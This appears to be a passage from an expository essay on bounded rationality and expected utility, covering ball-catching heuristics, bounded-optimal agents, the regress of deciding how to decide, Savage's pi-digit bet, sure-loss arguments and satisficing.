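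The prior may also match nobody's beliefs. In the two-state example, the dam is best only if a dry future has at least a 50% chance. If every expert puts that chance between 10% and 40%, the dam is still undominated, but none of them has a reason to build it. Similarly, a saver's equal shares imply certainty that all her funds have the same average return, and perhaps nobody is certain of that. Being undominated is a weak recommendation, since every plan in the table except the pipeline is undominated.

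Finally, the theorem does not account for the effort of finding a rule. Rougier notes that preferring a dominating rule assumes the two rules are otherwise equal, including in the resources needed to compute them. A better basket dominates the shopper's greedy one, and since nothing is uncertain, no prior can make the greedy basket best. But with enough items on sale, she may have no practical way to find the better one.

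Rougier adds that a person can know a rule is dominated without knowing which rule dominates it. Statisticians may keep using a dominated rule because they know of nothing better, and sometimes they keep using it even when they do. Charles Stein showed that maximum likelihood, a standard way of estimating unknown quantities, is dominated in one common problem when errors are measured by their squares, and he produced a rule that beats it. Maximum likelihood is still the main method in large areas of applied statistics. Camara's trilemma raises the same difficulty for whole patterns of choice, because a tractable rule with a guarantee may have to violate the axioms.

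The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, explain that an undominated rule may then not be best for any ordinary prior. They restore the connection by allowing priors that give some states infinitely small probabilities. This repairs the mathematics, but few people could recognise such a prior as their own opinion.

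### Catching a ball

The best-known everyday example of "as if" maximisation is a player catching a ball. *Embodied Heuristics* quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins as saying that the player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations". To predict where the ball will land, the player would need to know its starting speed and angle, its mass and the air resistance, and the prediction would still leave out wind and spin.

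The gaze heuristic avoids these quantities. Its simplest form applies when the ball is already high in the air. The player looks at the ball, starts running and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant. The physicist Seville Chapman had proposed a related rule in 1968 for the whole flight. The player runs so that the tangent of her gaze angle, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her, rises at a constant rate.

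Suppose a ball stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres from the batter. The table shows the tangent for three players who stand still in the ball's path. The calculation leaves out air resistance and the players' height, and rounds gravity to 10 metres per second squared.

| Time since the hit | Height of the ball | Player at 50 m | Player at 60 m | Player at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
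| 1 second | 15 m | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 seconds | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 15 m | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The tangent rises steadily for a player standing at the landing point. It rises faster and faster for a player who is too close to the batter, so she should run back. Its rise slows down for a player who is too far away, so she should run forward. If the player who is too far away runs in at 2.5 metres per second from the start, the tangent rises at a constant rate and she arrives just as the ball does, without needing to know in advance where it will land.

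Researchers have proposed further rules for catching balls that do not come straight at the player. *The predictive outfielder* describes one in which she keeps a constant bearing to the ball, and another in which she runs so that the ball's image follows a straight line. In an experiment by McLeod, Reed and Dienes, a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from where it would land. Catchers ran along curved paths, which is more consistent with following such rules than with running straight to a predicted spot.

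The rules do not cover everything a catcher does. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people do not use Chapman's rule to judge whether they can reach a ball. A player who steers by these rules has to keep watching the ball. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* contrasts this with the view that skilled fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait.

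### Heuristics from an optimal controller

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues tried to explain both ways of catching with one model. They simulated a catcher who sees the ball less accurately the further it is from the centre of her gaze, reacts with a delay and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. The program chose her movements to reduce her final distance from the ball, her uncertainty about its position and the energy she spent. At each step it planned the rest of the run, carried out the first movement, and planned again with the new information.

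These goals don't include keeping a constant bearing or a steadily rising tangent. Yet when the catcher had time to watch the ball throughout, the catcher's movements followed four of the proposed heuristics about as closely as people's movements had in the original experiments. This held even when Belousov and colleagues doubled all the distances.

The heuristics failed when the ball flew over the catcher's head and she could not reach it by running backwards or sideways. The best plan was then to turn away, run forward at full speed, and look for the ball again near the landing point, as human fielders sometimes do.

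The researchers then varied the catcher's reaction time and the reliability of her predictions. She ran straight to the predicted spot when her reactions were slow and her predictions were reliable. When her predictions were unreliable, she turned to look at the ball several times, and if her reactions were also slow, she missed it.

Defenders of expected utility may conclude that people who use these heuristics are not abandoning the standard, since an agent who weighs success against effort would often move in the same way. The model also predicts when the heuristics will fail. *Computational elements of natural vision* raises the question of how people with several heuristics decide when to switch between them. One possible answer, based on the model, is that the best way to run depends on the time available and the reliability of predictions.

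Defenders of heuristics may conclude that catching a ball does not require the calculation. The program had to solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step, whereas a player can get much the same result in many situations by watching an angle. When both methods produce the same path, we cannot tell from the path which one the player's brain uses. Catches where the paths differ are better evidence, and turning away from the ball suggests that people can predict as well as react.

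Neither side can take the word "optimal" in the title too literally. Belousov and colleagues acknowledge that their program only approximates the best policy, because it plans a limited distance ahead and treats future observations as if they will match its predictions. Which policy is best also depends on the chosen goals. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives exact policies for a simpler pursuit. The best policy is to head straight for the predicted meeting point if staying close to the target along the way earns no reward and later results are not discounted. If being far from the target during the pursuit is penalised, the best policy shifts towards chasing the target's current position. An observer who can freely choose the rewards and penalties can therefore make either kind of behaviour look optimal.

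### When agreement in the tidy case is evidence

Chapman's rule works perfectly for a ball that follows a parabola. He thought real balls came close enough, but *Paradoxical popups* (2008) says he was wrong to treat air resistance and the effect of spin as negligible. Fielders can still use the rule for routine fly balls, because they keep correcting their course. But spin can bend the path of a pop-up, a ball hit almost straight up, so much that the rule misleads them. When a strategy matches the best answer in a simplified case, that is evidence for using it elsewhere only if the reason for the match still applies.

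Some proofs clearly pass this test. The shopper's guarantee of half the best value does not depend on the number of items, so it holds in a shop too large for anyone to find the best basket. The long-run guarantee for regret matching holds whatever the opponent does. But the house-seller's reservation price is guaranteed to be best only in the market she calculated it for.

A rule's agreement with expected utility when there is one probability can also be useful evidence when the probabilities are almost precise. Suppose the water agency again faces wet, middle and dry futures, with the first two equally likely. If the chance of a dry future is between 35% and 40%, an agency that picks either flexible expansion or the dam gives up at most 2 units of expected utility. A rule that agrees with expected utility when there is one probability, and still picks one of these two plans in this range,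 therefore cannot do much harm. If the range is 10% to 60%, the wrong choice can lose up to 22 units, so agreement in the single-probability case is not the same reassurance.

If all the candidate rules agree with expected utility maximisation in simple cases, that agreement can't settle which one to use. Choosing by the lowest expected utility and choosing by the average of the lowest and highest both match ordinary maximisation when there is one probability, but they can pick different water plans when the range of probabilities is wide. Similarly, commitment agrees with expected utility when one career is clearly better, but this does not show that it is a good way to choose when neither is.

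Disagreeing with utility maximisation in the simple case does not rule out a strategy either. Dividing savings equally among investments usually does worse than the best division when the saver knows the true average returns, but it can do much better than relying on poor estimates of them.

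## Is expected utility still the standard when it cannot be computed?

A shopper who fills her basket with a greedy rule may miss the best basket. Whether that is a mistake depends on what expected utility is supposed to judge. Some philosophers use it to judge only acts, not how people chose them, while others use it to judge a whole way of deciding, including the effort of thinking. Binmore and Gigerenzer argue that it is the wrong standard wherever people cannot list everything that might happen.

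### A standard for acts, not a way of choosing them

The distinction between a criterion and a procedure has a well-known source in ethics. Critics of act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, objected that nobody could apply it to real moral problems. Bales replied in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) that they had failed to separate an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do, and that practical difficulties count only against the procedure.

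In the same way, the shopper's basket worth 48 is the right one even if she uses a shortcut and buys the one worth 30. She may still have good reason to use the shortcut.

Schwarz defends this distinction in his textbook, but he also found a puzzle in it. Suppose, with the same invented figures as before, that going left is worth 10 to a traveller, going right is worth 8, and calculating which is better costs 1. If she gives a probability q to the calculation sending her left, then

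EU(calculate) = q × (10 − 1) + (1 − q) × (8 − 1).

This is at most 9, and it is only 8 if q is 50%, so going left at once is always better. Schwarz generalises the argument in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, assuming that the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world. This assumption is reasonable because the result depends only on the traveller's probabilities and utilities. Expected utility theory then seems never to recommend calculating expected utilities.

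One possible solution is to compare calculating with other ways of deciding, such as trusting one's instincts, instead of comparing it with going left at a fork in the road. Schwarz is not convinced, because someone at the fork can apparently just go left without first choosing a way to decide.

Schwarz also considers what kind of person would need the calculation. The rules of probability require people to be certain of everything that follows from what they are certain of. A traveller who knows her own probabilities and utilities but not which option they favour breaks these rules, so her probabilities are incoherent. He concludes that maximising expected utility is then no longer clearly the right standard for her.

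Even if expected utility is still the standard, it may give little guidance to someone who cannot tell whether she has met it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares standards of rationality with Peano's axioms, which define correct arithmetic although nobody would use them to teach children to add. A teacher can pick a method that suits children and check whether it produces correct sums. Similarly, the shopper can prove, without finding the best basket, that her rule gets at least half its value. But a donor cannot check what her gift will do over the next thousand years, so the standard defines success for her without helping her choose a rule.

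### Counting the cost of thinking

Suppose a guess yields 5 on average, while a calculation yields 7 but takes time and effort worth 3. Guessing is better, netting 5 rather than 4. If the stakes doubled and the time and effort stayed the same, calculating would be better, netting 11 rather than 10.

The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality in 1971, meaning that a person maximises expected utility after taking into account the time and effort of deliberating. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths later developed a related approach called resource rationality, which explains mental shortcuts as good uses of limited time and computing power. On this view, someone who guesses in the example is maximising expected utility, because the comparison includes the effort each method takes.

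The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out a difficulty with Good's idea. If a person must use the best possible deliberation for each decision, she first has to find it, and that also takes time. They therefore judge the program that makes the decisions instead of judging each decision separately. A bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value of

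Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

among all the programs l that a machine M can run. Here p(E) is the probability of meeting an environment E, and V is how well the program does there, including any harm caused by its slowness.

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on the clock. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the best expected results in a tournament. A standard set by the best program the computer can hold is therefore always attainable, although Russell and Subramanian do not identify that program.

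The best program can be found in simpler cases, such as a mail sorter with several methods of reading addresses, where slower methods are more accurate. If each second taken lowers the value of the result by the same amount, the best program uses only the method with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. This is the comparison between 5 and 4 in the example. If the deadline is known, the best program uses the most accurate method that will finish in time.

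An uncertain deadline can make it better to use several methods in turn. Suppose a guess worth 5 is available immediately, a calculation worth 7 takes six minutes, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten minutes. An answer keeps its full value if it is ready by the deadline. Guessing alone yields 5. Calculating alone yields 2.8 on average, because it has only a 40% chance of finishing. Guessing first and then calculating yields an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8. In a simulation of the mail sorter, the best sequence of methods did about 7% better than the best single method when about six letters arrived per minute.

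### Who works out the best method

To make these comparisons, someone has to know what results each method produces and what resources it uses. For Russell and Subramanian, that person is the machine's designer, who supplies the utility function and the probabilities of different environments. People have no designer, but they can learn from experience which methods work.

Russell and Subramanian prove that a machine can learn in this way too. Suppose each method it learns is within 0.1 of the best method of the same speed, and its estimates of the methods' quality are off by at most 0.05. The resulting program is then at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 worse than the best one. The proof applies to machines that are given many similar problems and get feedback on each, so it is more relevant to the car dealers than to someone deciding whether to have a child.

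A machine can also manage without being given its deadline. It can run the best method that takes one minute, then the best that takes two, then four, doubling the time at each step. If the deadline comes after the first minute, the last method completed took more than a quarter of the time available. On a machine four times as fast, this procedure does at least as well as a program that was given the deadline from the start. If there is no deadline but every minute of delay lowers utility, the machine also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, and the right level depends on how much utility is lost per minute. Like Simon's house-seller, the machine can apply the level without being able to calculate it.

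Finding the best method is often harder than the original decision. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024) studies people who must choose between familiar options and ones they know less about, as the property developer did with her estate agents. Working out how much thought to give such choices is at least as hard as making them. As Bossaerts suggested, people may also discover how hard a problem is only as they work on it.

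### Deciding how to decide

Suppose the person choosing between guessing and calculating thinks the calculation is equally likely to yield 7 or 9. Subtracting 3 for the effort of calculating leaves 4 or 6, an average of 5, which is the same as the value of guessing. But if she could find out first which figure was right, she would calculate if it was 9 and guess if it was 7. That would give her 5.5 on average, or 5.25 after subtracting 0.25 for finding out. She therefore does better by first examining whether to calculate. However, to work this out she needed the odds and the figure of 0.25, and she could have spent effort on estimating those too.

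In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes the same regress for someone saving for retirement. She has to decide how much to save, how to make that decision, how to choose a method for making it, and so on. Each new problem seems more complete than the last because it includes options the last one left out.

The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, continued the regress through every finite level and beyond. His model describes how a person sees all her options, including every way she could improve her view of them. In the model, she always chooses the option she perceives as best. Lipman concluded that economists can, without contradiction, describe someone as having limited rationality and choosing optimally. This supports the economists' models, but it doesn't give the saver the figures she lacks.

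Thorstad objects that Lipman's limit has little to do with the problems people face. Each further level takes much more effort to think through, and the benefits soon shrink. The philosopher Jon Elster had suggested stopping at some level and doing something satisfactory. Thorstad replies that even a satisficer has to set an aspiration level and choose the order in which to consider options, and can deliberate about both.

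Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. An amount of saving is rational if no other amount has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way does after counting the effort it takes. Neither judgement depends on the other, so nobody has to solve an endless series of problems to make either one. Thorstad adds that people may face only the first few levels, because they cannot deliberately control their thinking beyond that. They may manage the level above ordinary deliberation largely through feelings that arise while they think, without forming beliefs about their own reasoning.

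This solves the regress as a problem about what makes a decision rational, but the saver may still be unable to tell whether her way of deciding is the best available.

### Betting on a digit of π

Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π raises a different problem. Suppose a person can win 10 by naming the millionth digit, and computing it would cost her 20. She thinks each of the ten digits is equally likely, so a guess has an expected value of 1. Computing the digit would lose her 10 overall, so she should guess.

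But the digit follows from the definition of π, so under Savage's theory she should already give the correct digit a probability of 100%. Her sensible decision not to calculate it depends on a probability of 10%, which the theory rules out. The same problem affects the comparison between 5 and 4 if the calculation would only reveal what follows from things the person already knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. In 1983 Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but describes it only incompletely. The person can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without breaking the rules of probability. The encyclopedia calls this a trick that changes the subject of her uncertainty. Another proposal is to count an outcome as possible until she finds that it contradicts her information. She could then give each digit a probability of 10%, but only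 by dropping the requirement that she know everything that follows from what she knows.

### Sure losses

A common argument for coherence is that other people can exploit anyone who lacks it. Suppose the cook thinks there is a 60% chance that the egg is good and a 60% chance that it is rotten. She would pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if the egg is good, and 60 for a ticket worth 100 if the egg is rotten. If she buys both, she pays 120 and gets back 100, so she loses 20 whatever happens. She can avoid the loss with almost no effort by noticing that the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

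The person betting on π can also suffer a sure loss. Someone who has computed the digit could pay her 1 in return for her promise to pay him 10 if the digit is the one he names. She would think this a fair price, but she is certain to lose 9. Spending 20 to compute the digit would not be worthwhile to avoid one such loss, but it would be to avoid three.

Another difference between the two cases is that anyone can exploit the cook's mistake without knowing anything about the egg, whereas exploiting the mistake about π requires the calculation that she skipped. If a mistake is very hard to find, other people may be no better at finding it than she is. This does not fully protect her, because she could still make a losing series of choices by accident, or someone with a faster computer could find the mistake.

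The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some philosophers reject complete consistency as a standard because it is impossible to check all of a person's beliefs for consistency. Others keep it as an ideal and measure how far people fall short. If the cook lowered both probabilities to 51%, for example, her sure loss would fall from 20 to 2.

Sure-loss arguments therefore give people a reason to remove incoherence when doing so takes little effort. They do not show that coherence is worth pursuing however much effort it takes, or that someone who cannot spare the effort to be fully coherent will do best by getting as close as she can.

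### Using the trilemma against the axioms

Camara's trilemma gives a stronger reason to doubt this. An investor with limited time to compute may have to violate the axioms to guarantee a fixed share of the best result, and she has good reason to do so if she cares about her results.

Camara argues that dropping the continuity axiom is not enough to save the theory. The greedy rule, which guarantees her at least half, violates only that axiom, but other good rules break different requirements. A person who takes the better of two rules' results, for example, may choose A over B from one menu and B over A from another, since the menu affects which rule she follows. A randomised method for someone who cares only about her largest payoff guarantees about 63% of the best possible result, but she may choose differently when she faces the same problem again.

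A defender of expected utility can reply that Camara ranks all these rules by the expected value of the investor's own objective, so expected utility is still the standard, and the investor has only given up making choices that look like a maximiser's. This is a good reply for anyone who uses expected utility to judge methods. Someone who uses it to judge acts can add that the best plan is still the right one, even though the investor cannot find it.

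However, the reply weakens one of the main arguments for expected utility, that a rational person's choices satisfy the axioms. If the investor is rational to violate them, the defender needs another reason to care about the expected value of the investor's objective. One possible reason is that the axioms describe how she would choose with unlimited computing power, and that those choices show what she is trying to achieve. But this assumes that those hypothetical choices are a good guide to the aims she has with limited computing power.

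### A reasonable method with a bad result

The two ways of defending expected utility can lead to different judgements of the same choice. Thorstad describes a traveller who will take the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her method may have been the best available, but the room she rejected had a much higher expected utility.

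The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when thinking is not worth the effort. Simon avoided this paradox by calling behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. By that definition, the traveller's booking would be rational too. Thorstad instead says her method was rational but her booking was not. He thinks this better explains why she would probably change her booking if someone pointed out the other room.

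He uses a well-known puzzle to support this. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a policy of usually trusting them may be rational. But it would be odd to conclude that 10 cents is therefore a rational answer.

The difference affects what people can blame each other for. In another of Thorstad's examples, a mother is so occupied with work, food and her children's education that she borrows more than she can repay, and her family is evicted. Her way of dividing her attention may have been rational, but Thorstad thinks her family can still blame her for taking the loan. He also argues that judgements about methods deserve at least as much weight as judgements about acts. On that view, someone who believes society owes housing to anyone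 who did not lose it through irrational choices could conclude that society owes her a home.

### Measuring success without utility

Critics of expected utility in large worlds argue that if nobody can list the possible outcomes, it is unclear what it would mean for one act to be the best. This is a stronger claim than that expected utility is hard to compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon's early writings still kept expected utility as the standard, and he described people as satisficing "because they have not the wits to maximize".

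A famous puzzle by Kahneman and Tversky shows how much the standard can depend on the model. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness says that a taxi in an accident was blue. The witness identified the colour correctly in 80% of tests, half of which used blue taxis. Most people put the chance that the taxi was blue at 80%. The usual calculation gives

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12/0.29, or about 41%.

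Some critics replied that the answer depends on a theory of how witnesses testify, which the puzzle does not include. For example, a witness who knows that blue taxis are rare might say "blue" only when very sure, and the error rate from the tests would then be wrong. We therefore have to decide what the small world contains before we can say that people have made a mistake.

But the critics also need a way to tell good heuristics from bad ones. They usually measure success at a particular task, such as the share of correct predictions. Sometimes this is enough. On new data, take-the-best was more accurate than regression and used fewer cues, so nobody had to weigh accuracy against effort. But if one method is right 75% of the time and takes ten minutes, and another is right 70% of the time and takes one minute, choosing between them requires a way to compare the extra accuracy with the extra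 time, which a utility function provides.

A standard of "good enough" still needs a measure of how good the results are. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an act is right if its results are good enough, and imagined a house-seller who is content with a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad answers that she has no good reason to turn down the extra money, since she could give it to charity if she did not want it. This objection applies to satisficing as a standard, but not to Simon's seller, who satisfices because she doesn't know whether a better offer will come.

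The critics can accept that they need a measure of success and still reject much of expected utility theory. Counting correct predictions does not require people to have probabilities for every event or consistent preferences between all imaginable acts. Russell and Subramanian also judge programs by an outside measure, and a good program need not contain any utilities. But their approach still requires probabilities for the environments in which the program will run, and in a large world perhaps nobody has them.

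Missing probabilities can also complicate the comparison between the benefits and costs of thinking. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional belief that free information can never hurt a decision-maker, and that apparent exceptions involve hidden costs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this principle can fail when probabilities are imprecise.

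Suppose a person will win 100 if a fair coin has landed heads, and she has no idea how likely it is to rain tomorrow in a distant city. A friend who knows both results offers to tell her, for free, whether "heads" and "rain" are both true or both false, or only one is true. If they match, her probability of heads becomes her probability of rain. If they differ, it becomes her probability of no rain. Both of those could be anything from 0 to 1, so the lowest expected value of her bet falls from 50 to 0 whichever answer she hears. If she judges bets by their lowest expected value, she would therefore pay to avoid hearing the answer.

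Hammond's decision trees combine parts of both positions, because a person stops adding detail when the tree is good enough and then maximises expected utility within it. As with the donor's gifts, though, her choice can depend on how she values what she left out.
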